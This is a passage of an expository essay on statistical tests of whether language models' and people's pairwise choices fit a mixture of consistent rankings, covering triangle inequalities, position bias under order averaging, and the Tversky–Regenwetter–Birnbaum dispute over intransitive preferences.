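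The triangle inequalities stop being sufficient at six options. Suppose a model chooses among A, B, C, X, Y and Z. A always loses to Y and Z, B always loses to X and Z, and C always loses to X and Y. Every other pair is an even split, including A against X, B against Y, and C against Z. These choices satisfy every triangle inequality, but no mixture of consistent rankings can produce them. Because X always beats B and Y always beats A, a ranking with A above X and B above Y would have to put A above X, X above B, B above Y, and Y above A, which is circular. The other pairs of results conflict in the same way, so each ranking can contain at most one of A over X, B over Y, and C over Z. The probabilities of these three results can therefore add up to at most 1 in any mixture, but here they add up to 1.5.

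The number of conditions then grows quickly. Regenwetter and colleagues report that six options require 910 inequalities, seven require 87,472, and eight at least 488 million. Nobody has a complete list for eight or more options. *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes*, a 2022 paper, argues that a manageable description for every number of options is out of reach because a closely related problem is NP-hard (meaning that no known method solves all large cases quickly).

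### Testing longer lists of options

Researchers can avoid the inequalities by looking directly for weights that reproduce the data. With seven options there are 5,040 rankings and 21 pairs. Wasson and colleagues used linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear constraints, to check whether any weighting of the rankings gave all 21 choice probabilities. But with twenty options there are more than two billion billion rankings, too many for a computer to list.

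In *Testing Probabilistic Models of Choice using Column Generation*, Smeulders, Davis-Stober and colleagues (2018) solve this problem by starting with a short list of rankings and adding to it as needed. The program first finds the weights that bring a mixture of the listed rankings as close as possible to the data. If the match is exact, the data fit a mixture and the search ends. Otherwise, the program scores each possible choice, such as A over B, with positive scores for choices that are too rare in the current mixture. It then looks for the ranking whose choices have the highest total score, adds it to the list, and recalculates the weights.

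The scores can also be used to prove that no mixture fits. The total for the data is the sum of each choice's score multiplied by its probability in the data. A mixture's total is a weighted average of its rankings' totals, so it can't be higher than the total of its highest-scoring ranking. If the data's total is higher than every possible ranking's, no mixture could have produced the data. The cycle-sum bound is a simple case in which A over B, B over C, and C over A each score 1, and every other choice scores 0. The highest-scoring rankings total 2, so no mixture can total more than 2.

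Finding the highest-scoring ranking is an NP-hard problem, so the program tries quick approximate searches first and uses an exact search only when they find nothing useful. Smeulders and colleagues tested it on lists of twenty options. The hardest cases were data that satisfied every triangle inequality but fitted no mixture. These took more than twenty minutes each on average, but less than half a minute after the researchers made the program stop as soon as no ranking could beat the data's total.

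### Why ordinary significance tests fail

So far, we have treated the choice probabilities as known. A researcher who samples answers sees only frequencies, which vary by chance. If a model has three equally likely characters with Condorcet's rankings, its true cycle sum is exactly 2, but nearly half of all experiments will give a sum above 2. Before rejecting the mixture explanation, the researcher needs to know whether the excess over 2 is larger than chance would explain.

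The usual approach is a likelihood-ratio test, which compares the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting mixture with their likelihood when the choice probabilities can take any values. The test statistic, G², is twice the difference between the logarithms of these two likelihoods. In many problems, G² follows a chi-square distribution if the simpler model is true, so the researcher can look up the p-value in a table.

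That distribution is wrong here because the polytope has boundaries. If the observed frequencies fall inside it, some mixture matches them exactly, so G² is 0. If they fall outside, the best-fitting mixture lies on the surface. When the true probabilities lie on one flat face, as in Condorcet's example, about half of all samples fall inside and give a G² of 0. For the other half, G² follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. Statisticians call this weighted combination a chi-bar-square distribution.

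For example, suppose a researcher asks about each of three pairs 25 times, and the model makes the cyclic choice 19 times for each pair. The cycle sum is 2.28. The best-fitting mixture has all three probabilities at 2/3, which gives a G² of 3.11. The correct p-value is 0.039, so the researcher would reject the mixture at the usual 5 per cent level. The ordinary chi-square table gives a p-value twice as large, 0.078, and a researcher who used it would not reject the mixture.

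With more options, several faces can meet at the best-fitting point, and the correct distribution is a weighted mixture of chi-squares with different degrees of freedom. The weights depend on the shape of the polytope around that point, so they must be calculated for each dataset. Regenwetter and Davis-Stober (2008) note in *There Are Many Models of Transitive Preference* that tests of weak stochastic transitivity have the same boundary problem, and that it invalidates many published analyses.

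The number of triangle inequalities the data break is a poor guide to whether a mixture of consistent rankings can be ruled out. When Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on gambles, one person's choices broke six of the twenty inequalities, all by tiny amounts, with a p-value of 0.34. Another person's choices broke only one, but the p-value was lower, at 0.20. The inequalities have to be tested together, because with so many separate tests some would probably look significant by chance.

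Another approach is to compute a Bayes factor, which measures how much the data should shift our relative confidence in two models, here the mixture and a model that allows any choice probabilities. The researcher first treats all possible sets of choice probabilities as equally likely, so the initial chance that a set lies in the polytope is the polytope's share of the total volume. The researcher then updates on the observed choices, draws thousands of sets from the updated distribution, and finds the share that lies in the polytope. The Bayes factor is this new share divided by the original one.

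In the example with 19 cyclic choices out of 25, about 6.7 per cent of the plausible points lie in the polytope, compared with 67 per cent before the choices were observed, so the Bayes factor is about ten to one against the mixture.

Unlike a significance test, a Bayes factor can also provide evidence for the mixture, but with three options that evidence is always weak. Even if every plausible point lies in the polytope, the share inside it rises only from two thirds to one, so the Bayes factor can't exceed 1.5. With five options it can reach about 20.

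Each Bayes factor requires thousands of checks, and earlier studies used tens of thousands of hours of processor time on them. For eight options and 10,000 points, Smeulders and colleagues' method took fifteen minutes on average using only exact searches. Adding the quick approximate searches cut this to about one minute, and also reusing rankings and inequalities from one check to the next cut it to about one second.

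Researchers who study language models can sometimes avoid sampling error. Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities of the two answers directly from each model's output distribution, so they had no sampled frequencies to test. This requires a model that answers without reasoning first and a company that makes those probabilities available.

### Where the common noise models fit

Researchers often model a noisy chooser without using characters. They assume that each option's utility is a fixed average plus random noise that varies from question to question, and that the chooser picks the option with the higher utility.

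If the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, P(AB) depends only on the difference between the average utilities of A and B, and a larger difference gives a higher probability. If P(AB) and P(BC) are both at least one half, A's average utility is at least as high as B's, and B's is at least as high as C's. The difference between A and C is then at least as large as either of the other two differences, so P(AC) must be at least as large as both P(AB) and P(BC), a condition called strong stochastic transitivity.

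The Bradley–Terry model belongs to this family. It makes P(AB) a logistic function of the difference between the options' scores:

P(AB) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

This is stricter than strong stochastic transitivity, because any two of the probabilities determine the third. If P(AB) is 0.7 and P(BC) is 0.6, the odds are 7 to 3 and 3 to 2. Multiplying them gives odds of 7 to 2 for A over C, so P(AC) must be about 0.78. In *Probabilistic Choice Induced by Strength of Preference*, Cavagnaro and Regenwetter (2023) drop the specific formula and assume only that a stronger preference makes a choice more likely.

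A Thurstonian model treats each option's utility as an independent draw from a normal distribution. If the variances differ between options, strong stochastic transitivity can fail. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.05, 0.05 and 3. A is only slightly better than B on average, but their utilities vary so little that A beats B with probability P(AB) ≈ 0.92. C is much worse on average, but its utility varies so widely that P(BC) is only about 0.62 and P(AC) about 0.63. Strong stochastic transitivity would require P(AC) to be at least 0.92.

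The majority relation is still transitive, because in any Thurstonian model the option with the higher average wins more than half the time. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2024) shows that a broad class of models, including this one, satisfies an intermediate condition called moderate stochastic transitivity. If P(AB) and P(BC) are both at least one half, P(AC) is at least the smaller of the two. In the example, P(AC) is just above the smaller one.

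With five or fewer options, some mixture of rankings fits any choices that meet this intermediate condition. If P(AC) is at least as large as the smaller of P(AB) and P(BC), then P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) is at most the larger of those two, which can't exceed 1. Choices with a transitive majority relation can therefore break the triangle inequality only when P(AC) is lower than both P(AB) and P(BC), as it was for the man Jim envied.

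Any Thurstonian model can be written as a mixture of consistent rankings, however many options there are. Each time the model draws a utility for every option, the draws rank the options, and exact ties have probability zero. The chance of each ranking is its weight in the mixture, so P(AB) is the total weight of the rankings that put A above B. The argument doesn't require the utilities to be normally distributed. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) explains that Block and Marschak established in 1960 that random utilities and mixtures of rankings produce the same pairwise choice probabilities.

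| Model | Can the majority relation have a cycle? | Strong stochastic transitivity guaranteed? | Always fits a mixture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | No | Yes | Yes |
| Thurstonian, equal variances | No | Yes | Yes |
| Thurstonian, unequal variances | No | No | Yes |
| Mixture of rankings | Yes | No | Yes |
| One ranking, same rate of slips on every pair | No | Yes | Yes |
| One ranking, different rates of slips | No | No | No |

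The last two rows assume that slips happen less than half the time.

A good fit to a Thurstonian or Bradley–Terry model therefore can't show that the answers came from one noisy chooser. The Thurstonian example above has the same choice probabilities as a population of characters that never make mistakes, of which about 57 per cent rank ABC, 34 per cent rank CAB, and 9 per cent have other rankings. A model that has one ranking and gives the wrong answer 30 per cent of the time on every pair also gives the same choice probabilities as a model with two reliable characters, one that has this ranking and appears 70 per cent of the time, and one that has the opposite ranking. If each question goes to a new conversation, no number of repetitions will distinguish the two models.

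## Can averaging make incoherent answers look coherent?

Averaging can easily make incoherent answers look coherent. Suppose a model has two characters, each of which answers half the time. One always chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. The other makes the opposite choices. Neither has a consistent ranking, but every pooled choice probability is one half. The majority relation contains only ties, the cycle sum is 1.5, and a Bradley–Terry model that gives all three options the same score fits perfectly. A researcher would probably conclude that the model was indifferent.

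Averaging can hide a cycle even when the characters don't cancel out exactly. Suppose 40 per cent of the answers come from a character with the cycle A over B over C over A, and 60 per cent from a character that ranks C over B over A. Only the cyclic character chooses A over B or B over C, so P(AB) and P(BC) are both 0.4. Both characters choose C over A, so P(CA) is 1. The majority relation is then C over B over A, and the data satisfy both the triangle inequality and strong stochastic transitivity. All of this holds as long as the cyclic character supplies less than half the answers.

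A single cyclic chooser can also look like a mixture of consistent characters if it is noisy enough. If it follows its cycle a third of the time and answers at random otherwise, it makes each cyclic choice with probability 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3. Three equally likely characters with Condorcet's rankings give the same probabilities. The majority relation still has a cycle, but the triangle inequality can't distinguish the cyclic chooser from the mixture.

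| Who answers | P(AB) | P(BC) | P(CA) | Cycle sum | Consistent characters that give the same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cyclic character and its reverse, equally often | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.5 | ABC and CBA, equally often |
| A cyclic character (40%) and CBA (60%) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.8 | CAB (40%), BCA (40%) and CBA (20%) |
| One cyclic chooser, random two thirds of the time | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.0 | ABC, BCA and CAB, equally often |

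Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, invented similar cases to criticise how Regenwetter and colleagues test for transitivity. In one, a person answers all three questions once in each of 100 rounds. The answers form a cycle in 66 rounds and the reverse cycle in the other 34. No round is transitive, yet the pooled proportions are almost the same as for someone who divides the rounds about equally between the orders ABC, BCA and CAB.

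In another of Birnbaum's examples, a person chooses A over B in 79.5 per cent of 200 rounds, B over C in 60 per cent, and C over A in 59.5 per cent. The cycle sum is 1.99, just under the limit of 2. But all three cyclic choices occur together in 71 rounds, whereas independent answers with these proportions would produce only about 57. Birnbaum gets an almost perfect fit by assuming that the person has cyclic preferences in 66 per cent of rounds and ranks the options ACB in the rest, with slips on about a fifth of the answers. No mixture of consistent rankings with slips fitted the data nearly as well.

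Birnbaum advises analysing whole patterns of answers instead of the proportions for each pair. This works only if the answers in a round are statistically dependent. When each question goes to a new conversation with a language model, the three answers are independent draws, so grouping them into rounds adds no information.

### Why pairwise data can't reveal the characters' shares

Even if a researcher knew that every character was consistent, the choice probabilities would usually not reveal which characters the model has. Three options allow six rankings, whose weights must add up to 1. That leaves five weights free to vary, but there are only three pairwise choice probabilities from which to infer them.

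For example, an equal mix of ABC and CBA chooses each option half the time in every pair, and so does an equal mix of BCA and ACB. Every character in the first model puts B in the middle, while the second model has one character that ranks B first and another that ranks it last. No amount of pairwise data can distinguish the two models, which matters to anyone worried about a character that ranks B last. The problem gets worse with more options. Five options have 120 rankings but only ten pairs, and ten options have more than 3.6 million rankings but only 45 pairs.

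The data do limit the possible shares. A consistent character ranks ABC exactly when it chooses A over B and B over C. If P(AB) is 0.9 and P(BC) is 0.8, characters that choose differently on at least one of these pairs have at most 30 per cent of the weight, so ABC's share is between 70 and 80 per cent. If every probability is one half, its share can be anything from 0 to 50 per cent. The limits are therefore of little use unless the answers are lopsided.

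The shares can be calculated exactly in one special case, when the cycle sum is 2. Every character must then agree with two of the three choices in the cycle, which leaves only ABC, BCA and CAB. Each one's share follows from a single choice probability. But this depends on having already ruled out cyclic characters, and the last row of the table shows that a cyclic character could produce the same data.

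### What happens when a model always picks the first option

Characters this neatly opposed are unusual in tests of language models, but some models do pick an option because of where it appears. Averaging over the orders in which the options are presented can hide this completely.

Suppose a model ignores the options and always picks the one listed first. If a researcher lists the pairs as A or B, B or C, and C or A, the answers form a cycle. If the last pair is listed as A or C instead, the answers fit the ranking A, B, C. Both results come from the order in which the options are listed. Asking about each pair in both orders and averaging the answers removes this effect, but it gives every pair a choice probability of one half, which is also what a coherent chooser who is indifferent among the options would give.

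In an appendix to *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues report that order effects became rarer in larger models but persisted in the best ones. When GPT-4o had no firm preference between two outcomes, it often answered "A" in both orders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Averaging over the two orders turned these answers into 50–50 splits. Across a wide range of models, it also made the fitted utilities much better at predicting choices the researchers had held back.

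Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have learned to express indifference by repeating a letter when they have to choose. In their example, GPT-4o chose between money and a car. It consistently took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000, but at $3,000 it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. Since the model responded sensibly to the larger and smaller sums, they argue that its repeated "A" meant it had no strong preference at $3,000.

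### Indifference or bias?

A simpler explanation is that the model has a constant pull towards one position or letter. Let d be the strength of its preference for X over Y, and let b be the strength of a pull towards the first position, both measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). Then the log-odds of choosing X are:

- d + b when X comes first
- d − b when X comes second

At temperature 0, the model chooses X in both orders if d is greater than b, and Y in both orders if d is less than −b. If d is between −b and b, it picks whichever option comes first. Giving the same letter in both orders therefore shows only that any preference is weaker than the pull toward the first option.

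The improvement in fit doesn't help us decide between these explanations. When the options are shown in only one order, many wins have nothing to do with the options themselves, and averaging cancels these wins out. The fit should therefore improve whether the pull is a learned way of expressing indifference or just a defect.

The car example doesn't settle the matter either, because a constant pull predicts the same answers at all three sums. The difference would show up at nearby sums. If GPT-4o also repeated its letter at $3,500, and a repeated letter meant indifference, then the car would be exactly as good as $3,000 and exactly as good as $3,500, so the two sums would be equally good. But GPT-4o would presumably choose $3,500 over $3,000. A repeated letter can therefore represent the indifference that a utility function requires only if it occurs at one exact sum.

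Mazeika and colleagues seem to be right about where order effects occur. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked seven open models to choose between investment portfolios, presenting each pair in both orders. When one portfolio was better on both return and risk, position decided the choice in none of the 1,260 pairs. When a higher return came with a higher risk, position decided the choice in 14 per cent of pairs. When the two portfolios had equal utility according to the model's estimated preferences, it did so in 42 per cent.

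Buchanan and Foster nevertheless explain this as a bias. They argue that the pull towards a position is always present in the model's internal scores but changes the answer only when the preference is weak. When they asked four of the models to explain their reasoning before choosing, the estimated pull grew several times stronger in three of them and switched from the first option to the second in the fourth, Qwen 3 8B. It's hard to see why a learned signal for indifference would behave like this.

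Being unsure is also different from being indifferent. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) cites Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's finding that order matters in multiple-choice tests when a model is uncertain between its top answers. The 2026 study itself found that the position of the options made 7.8 per cent of items flip between an answer and an abstention, but changed the overall abstention rate by only 0.21 percentage points because most of the flips cancelled out in the average.

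### When the tie disappears

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found that models' 50–50 splits often change when researchers run the models differently. We might expect the splits to stay the same if the models were really indifferent. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas with no rule-based answer, asking each question 20 times in each order of the two options. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave mostly the same letter in both orders on all 18 dilemmas, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so on 11. On one dilemma, Opus answered "B" all 40 times, so averaging over the two orders produced a tie.

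Some matches would happen by chance. A model that tossed a fair coin for every answer would give the same majority letter in both orders on about 34 per cent of dilemmas, or about six out of 18. DeepSeek and Opus were well above this. Claude Sonnet 5, with nine out of 18, was not clearly above it, and Won and colleagues leave its case undecided.

Won and colleagues then let DeepSeek reason before answering, and the number of dilemmas with a repeated letter fell from 18 to four. Its averaged choices also moved further from 50–50, rising from 0.06 to 0.63 on a scale from 0 (all ties) to 1 (all unanimous). The indifference reading could still be right if DeepSeek had no preferences until it reasoned its way to some, and Won and colleagues don't claim that the answers given with reasoning are the model's true values.

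The reply is less convincing for Opus. Its score rose from 0.34 to 0.66 when the researchers sent the questions directly to the model instead of through Anthropic's command-line program, with reasoning off both times. Turning on reasoning reduced the repeated letters further but left the score about the same. The command-line program adds its own instructions, which could have affected the preferences themselves. Still, a tie that depends on which program sends the question is weak evidence that the model has no preference.

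Position effects can also vary between runs of the same test. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) analyses 27 runs in which language models chose between human and AI-written texts. Position decided between 8 and 84 per cent of items, with a median of 40 per cent. In two runs of the same comparison on the same day, GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11 per cent of the time in the first run and 49 per cent in the second. If choosing by position were a stable way of expressing indifference, the rate shouldn't change that much in a day.

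### What models do when they can say they are indifferent

Another approach is to let the model declare a tie. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models the extra answers "equal preference" and "depends". When the models stated their preferences, they used these answers between 48 and 100 per cent of the time. Forcing a choice had concealed many neutral answers, although "depends" can mean that the question lacks detail rather than that the two options are equally good.

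*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tried something similar with GPT-4o, the model in the car example. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than lives in others. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it answered "no preference" for every pair of countries. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, it favoured some countries, even after the researchers averaged over both orders of each pair.

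If GPT-4o expressed indifference by choosing the same position each time, its forced answers should have averaged out to ties as well. They didn't, so either it wasn't indifferent or it doesn't always express indifference this way. I lean towards the first explanation for this topic, because post-training probably teaches models to say that all lives are equal whatever their other answers imply. The test also used rating scales instead of a choice between two letters, so it doesn't directly check the car example.

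Telling a model that a user has no preference doesn't produce steady answers either. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose on behalf of a simulated user, and some prompts said the user had no preference about, say, colour. The models could usually report this correctly. But when they changed only the user's attitude to risk or another unrelated trait, the models' choices shifted noticeably in 38 to 76 per cent of 477 scenarios, depending on the model. Telling two models to take the first option in a tie still left 30 to 90 per cent of the questions affected.

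These were a simulated user's preferences, which may work differently from the model's own. But the models did not simply fall back on one position when they had no preference to follow. Ren and colleagues also point out that neutrality doesn't require a 50–50 split. Someone who doesn't care about the colour of a phone case might always choose the grey one out of habit.

Overall, the evidence favours a bias that matters most when preferences are weak. Averaging over both orders is still better than asking in only one. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found that position bias contributes to cycles. For stronger judges, asking in both orders mitigated this bias better than choosing one order at random, with reductions of 17 to 44 per cent. But a tie after averaging shouldn't count as evidence that the model finds the options equally good.

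### How order averaging can hide a real cycle

The pull towards a position can hide cyclic preferences as well as consistent ones. Suppose that, without any pull, a model would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A with probability 0.8 each. The cycle sum would be 2.4, too high for any fixed mixture of consistent rankings. Now suppose the model also has a pull of 2.6 towards the first option, about what Buchanan and Foster estimated for Llama 3.1 8B when it reasoned before choosing. It would make each cyclic choice 98 per cent of the time when the favoured option comes first, but only 23 per cent when it comes second. Averaged over both orders, the probability of each cyclic choice is about 0.61, and the cycle sum falls to 1.82.

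The data now look compatible with a mixture of consistent characters. The majority relation still has a cycle, but each choice in it has a probability of only 0.61, so a researcher would need many more trials to be confident of it. At temperature 0, the pull is stronger than every preference, so all three pairs would average to exactly one half and the cycle would vanish. We would most expect intransitive choices in close comparisons, which are also the ones that order averaging is most likely to turn into ties.

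Keeping the results for the two orders separate would avoid some of this confusion. Suppose half the answers come from a character that prefers X and half from one that prefers Y, and order affects neither character. At temperature 1, the model will choose X about half the time in each order. A model that always picks the first option will also average half across the two orders, but it will choose X every time when X comes first and never when it comes second.

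For this reason, Ren and colleagues measured changes within each order before averaging. If a new trait raises the chance of choosing X from 0.5 to 0.8 when X comes first, and lowers it from 0.5 to 0.2 when X comes second, the average stays at 0.5, but their method would record a change of 0.3.

### Averaging over different questions

Benchmarks often average over questions as well. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge which of two models had followed an instruction better. In four sets of three models, GPT-4-Turbo's judgements formed cycles on about 4 to 8 per cent of instructions, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 21 to 23 per cent. But when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgements over all the instructions and both orders of the two answers, they found no cycles among 20 models.

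They suggest that there were too few cyclic judgements to outweigh the transitive ones. Opposite cycles could also have cancelled out. If a judge prefers model A to B, B to C and C to A on one instruction, and has the reverse preferences on another, the two cycles cancel in the average, just as the two opposed characters' answers did. A transitive leaderboard therefore doesn't show that the judge was transitive on any particular instruction.

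### Cycles that come from chance

Small samples cause the opposite problem, making a model look incoherent when it has no cyclic preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues warn that this is especially likely when people are close to indifferent and forced choice doesn't let them say so. They suspect this problem affected Amos Tversky's 1969 experiment on intransitive preferences, in which some of the gambles were very similar.

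A model that picks each answer by coin toss shows a cycle in one triple in four when a researcher asks about each pair once. Taking the majority answer over a larger odd number of trials, even 1,001, gives the same rate, because one option always gets a majority and both are equally likely to get it.

More trials do make a false cycle less likely if the model has a real ranking. The table gives the chance of a false cycle when the model ranks A above B and B above C, and follows this ranking with the same probability on every pair.

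| Trials per pair | Probability 0.5 | Probability 0.6 | Probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 24% | 21% |
| 11 | 25% | 19% | 7% |
| 101 | 25% | 2% | Almost 0% |

With an even number of trials, some pairs will tie, and a tie prevents a strict cycle. A model that answers at random will therefore show cycles in about 11 per cent of triples after ten trials per pair, and 14 per cent after twenty. More trials make the model look less coherent because exact ties become rarer. False cycles can appear in more than one in four triples if one pair is close and the other two are clear, as in the example from Tsetlin and colleagues.

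Twenty options make 1,140 triples, so a model that answered every question once at random would produce about 285 cycles, or 25 per cent of the triples. GPT-3.5-Turbo's cycle rate as a judge was not far below that, at 21 to 23 per cent. Xu and colleagues think that the model often couldn't tell which reply was better, and that biases such as favouring a reply for its position decided most of its choices.

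An indifferent model can therefore get very different results depending on how it breaks ties. If it picks at random and the researcher asks each question once, a quarter of the triples will be cycles. If it always picks the first option and the researcher averages over both orders, there will be no cycles.

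## What did the dispute over human choices establish?

Psychologists faced the same problem with people. Their argument over how to tell cyclic preferences from changing ones grew out of an experiment that Amos Tversky published in 1969, and it was still going on fifty years later.

### Tversky's gambles

Tversky used five gambles, each shown as a wheel of chance with a single prize. When Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment, they converted the prizes to 2007 dollars. In their version, the safest gamble offered 11 chances in 24 of winning $22.40. Each riskier gamble added $1.40 to the prize and had one fewer chance in 24 of winning, ending with 7 chances in 24 of winning $28.

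Tversky expected some people to judge neighbouring gambles by their prizes, because the chances of winning looked almost the same, and distant gambles by the chances, because those clearly differed. Such a person would choose the $28 gamble over the $26.60 one, the $26.60 gamble over the $25.20 one, and so on down the list, but would choose the $22.40 gamble over the $28 one. Decision theorists call this rule a lexicographic semiorder.

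Tversky gave 18 volunteers a preliminary test and picked eight who seemed prone to such choices. They chose between the gambles in each of the ten pairs 20 times over five weekly sessions. He mixed in other gambles to make their earlier answers harder to remember. Some people's majority relations had cycles, and Tversky concluded that their preferences were intransitive.

The case of Jim's adviser shows that this conclusion doesn't follow. The statistics were also wrong. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data with a test that allowed for the boundary problem, and found only one significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity.

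Few people noticed Iverson and Falmagne's paper. Regenwetter and colleagues found that it was cited fewer than 25 times over twenty years, while Tversky's was cited more than 600 times. By their count, 110 studies published after 1985 still reported that Tversky had shown violations of transitivity or of rational choice in general. In 2005, Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson reached the opposite conclusion from Iverson and Falmagne. In their Bayesian comparison, Tversky's account did better than the other models they considered, but those models did not include a mixture of rankings.

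### The reanalysis

Regenwetter and colleagues tested directly whether a mixture of rankings could explain the choices of Tversky's eight participants. Six had choice proportions that no mixture could match exactly, but only one differed significantly from what a mixture allows (p = 0.01), and another was borderline (p = 0.05). Since Tversky had chosen these eight for their apparent intransitivity, one significant result is weak evidence against the mixture. If the other ten volunteers would have passed, that is one failure in 18, about what chance alone could produce.

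Regenwetter and colleagues also tested 107 data sets in which the original researchers had pooled many people's answers. Twelve fell outside the limits for a mixture, four of them significantly. A 5 per cent error rate would allow about five false alarms in 107 tests, so they attributed the four to chance. That comparison is generous, because the 5 per cent rate applies to populations exactly on the boundary of what a mixture can produce, and a population well inside the boundary would almost never fail the test.

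Pooled answers are weak evidence about individuals. A group of people with different rankings is a mixture, and a few people with cyclic preferences could easily go unnoticed in it. Regenwetter and colleagues didn't base their argument on these data, partly because people in some of the original studies could look back at their earlier answers and change them.

Regenwetter and colleagues found only two other studies that had asked each individual the same questions many times without selecting the participants first. One, by Tsai and Böckenholt, had no significant violations among five people, and the other, by Waite, had four among twelve grey jays.

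### An experiment without screening

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment with 18 students, whom they did not screen. They used three sets of five gambles. The first was Tversky's, with the updated prizes. In the second, every gamble was worth $8.80 on average, which made the choices harder. The third had prizes such as 15 sandwiches or 40 film rentals. Each student answered every question 20 times, with unrelated gambles mixed in, and made 818 choices. At the end, each student played one of the chosen gambles for real.

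| Set of gambles | Students outside the limits for a mixture | Significantly outside |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky's, updated | 4 of 18 | 1 |
| Equal average value | 8 of 18 | 1 |
| Non-cash prizes | 6 of 18 | 0 |

According to the paper's table of results, 36 of the 54 data sets fitted a mixture perfectly, though its text gives 23. Two of the 54 tests failed significantly, which is again no more than chance could produce. However, both failures came from the same student, which would happen only about 4 per cent of the time if two false alarms fell at random among the data sets. This student probably wasn't choosing by a fixed mixture of rankings. That doesn't prove the student had cyclic preferences, because mistakes that are more common on some pairs than on others could also break the triangle inequality.

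Regenwetter and colleagues checked whether the test could detect violations by simulating one experiment for each of 1,000 sets of choice probabilities, picked at random from those that no mixture can produce. The test rejected the mixture in 77 per cent of the experiments, and none of the simulated data sets fitted a mixture perfectly. This is good evidence that the students' results were not due to small samples. The simulations didn't cover cyclic choosers whose pooled answers happen to stay within the limits.

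The experiment also showed that the cycle rate is a poor guide to whether a student's answers pass the test. Many earlier studies had just counted cycles. To do the same, Regenwetter and colleagues grouped each student's first answers to the ten questions, then the second answers, and so on. This gave 20 sets of answers with ten triples each, or 200 triples for each student and set of gambles. The student who failed the test had 29 cycles with one set of gambles and 46 with the other. Twelve data sets that passed had more than 29. One of them had 55, more than the 50 that a student would average by tossing a coin for every answer.

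The number of cycles also depends on which answers break the ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine someone who prefers the larger of any two numbers from 0 to 101, with a single exception. If the exception is preferring 0 to 2, there is one cycle. If it is preferring 0 to 101, there are 100, because every number in between completes one.

### Birnbaum's objection

Birnbaum accepted that weak stochastic transitivity is the wrong test, that Iverson and Falmagne were right about Tversky's data, and that the evidence against transitivity was "underwhelming". He objected to using the triangle inequality as the replacement test, because a mixture that contains cyclic choosers can satisfy it, as in his invented cases.

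He also doubted that people's answers are independent. The test by Regenwetter and colleagues treats each answer as a new draw from the person's rankings, unaffected by earlier answers. But if someone answers the same question twice within a few minutes, we would expect the two answers to match more often than independent draws would.

In an earlier study with Gutierrez, Birnbaum asked 327 people to choose between gambles like Tversky's, presenting each pair twice. On one pair, 71 people changed their answer, whereas about 146 would have if the two answers had been independent. Most of this gap probably comes from lasting differences between people, so it is mainly evidence against treating a group's pooled answers as independent draws.

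To study individuals, Birnbaum compared the 20 rounds of answers that each of the 18 students gave to Tversky's gambles. For 15 of the students, rounds further apart in time tended to agree less. If the answers were independent, about half the students would show this pattern, and the chance of at least 15 showing it would be 0.004. In an experiment by Birnbaum and Bahra, a few people followed one ranking perfectly for at least two rounds of 20 questions, and later followed the reverse ranking perfectly for at least two rounds. These people seem to have had more than one consistent ranking, but they kept each one for a while instead of drawing a new one for every question.

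### The reply

In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), including Regenwetter, defended the original analysis. They pointed out that only the calculation of p-values assumes independent answers, not the triangle inequality itself. If the weights of a person's rankings drift during an experiment, the choice probabilities still obey the inequality at every moment, so their average obeys it too, provided the questions are spread evenly over time.

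Cha and colleagues then applied a standard test of independence, which counts how often a person's successive answers to the same question differ. They ran it once for each student and pair of gambles, and only about 3 per cent of the 540 tests showed a significant violation. They also criticised two formal tests that Birnbaum had published in 2012, because their false-alarm rates were unknown. In simulations with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the actual rates varied with the choice probabilities. No student failed Birnbaum's tests on all three sets of gambles. Cha and colleagues would have expected such failures if the students' answers depended on one another.

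I find this part of the reply unconvincing. The simulated false-alarm rates ranged only from 4.2 to 6.4 per cent, so Birnbaum's tests were not far off. The standard test is also weak with only 20 answers. Suppose a student chooses A over B with probability 0.7 in the first ten trials and 0.3 in the last ten. Successive answers would differ about 8.1 times on average, compared with 9.5 for independent answers with a steady probability of one half. The test detects a problem only when the count is more than four away from 9.5, so it would usually miss a change this large. Birnbaum's tests combine all ten pairs, which makes a gradual change easier to detect.

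Cha and colleagues made a more useful check by dropping the first four trials for each pair, in case the students had needed time to settle down. The mixture still did well, with three significant failures in 54 instead of two. The new failure came from Participant 4, whom Birnbaum had already singled out. With Tversky's gambles, this student made the following choices:

- $25.20 over $23.80 in 80 per cent of trials
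- $26.60 over $25.20 in 85 per cent
- $28 over $26.60 in 90 per cent
- $23.80 over $28 in 80 per cent

These are the choices that Tversky's rule predicts. The four probabilities add up to 3.35, but a mixture of rankings allows at most 3 for a loop of four. In the full data, the student's departure from the mixture was not significant (p = 0.09 in the original analysis). Without the first four trials, the p-value was 0.01. Birnbaum had been cautious about this student because anyone who looks through enough combinations of gambles will find an odd one. That caution still seems right, but this is one of the better candidates for a real cycle in the experiment, despite the nonsignificant result in the original analysis.

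### Asking every question twice

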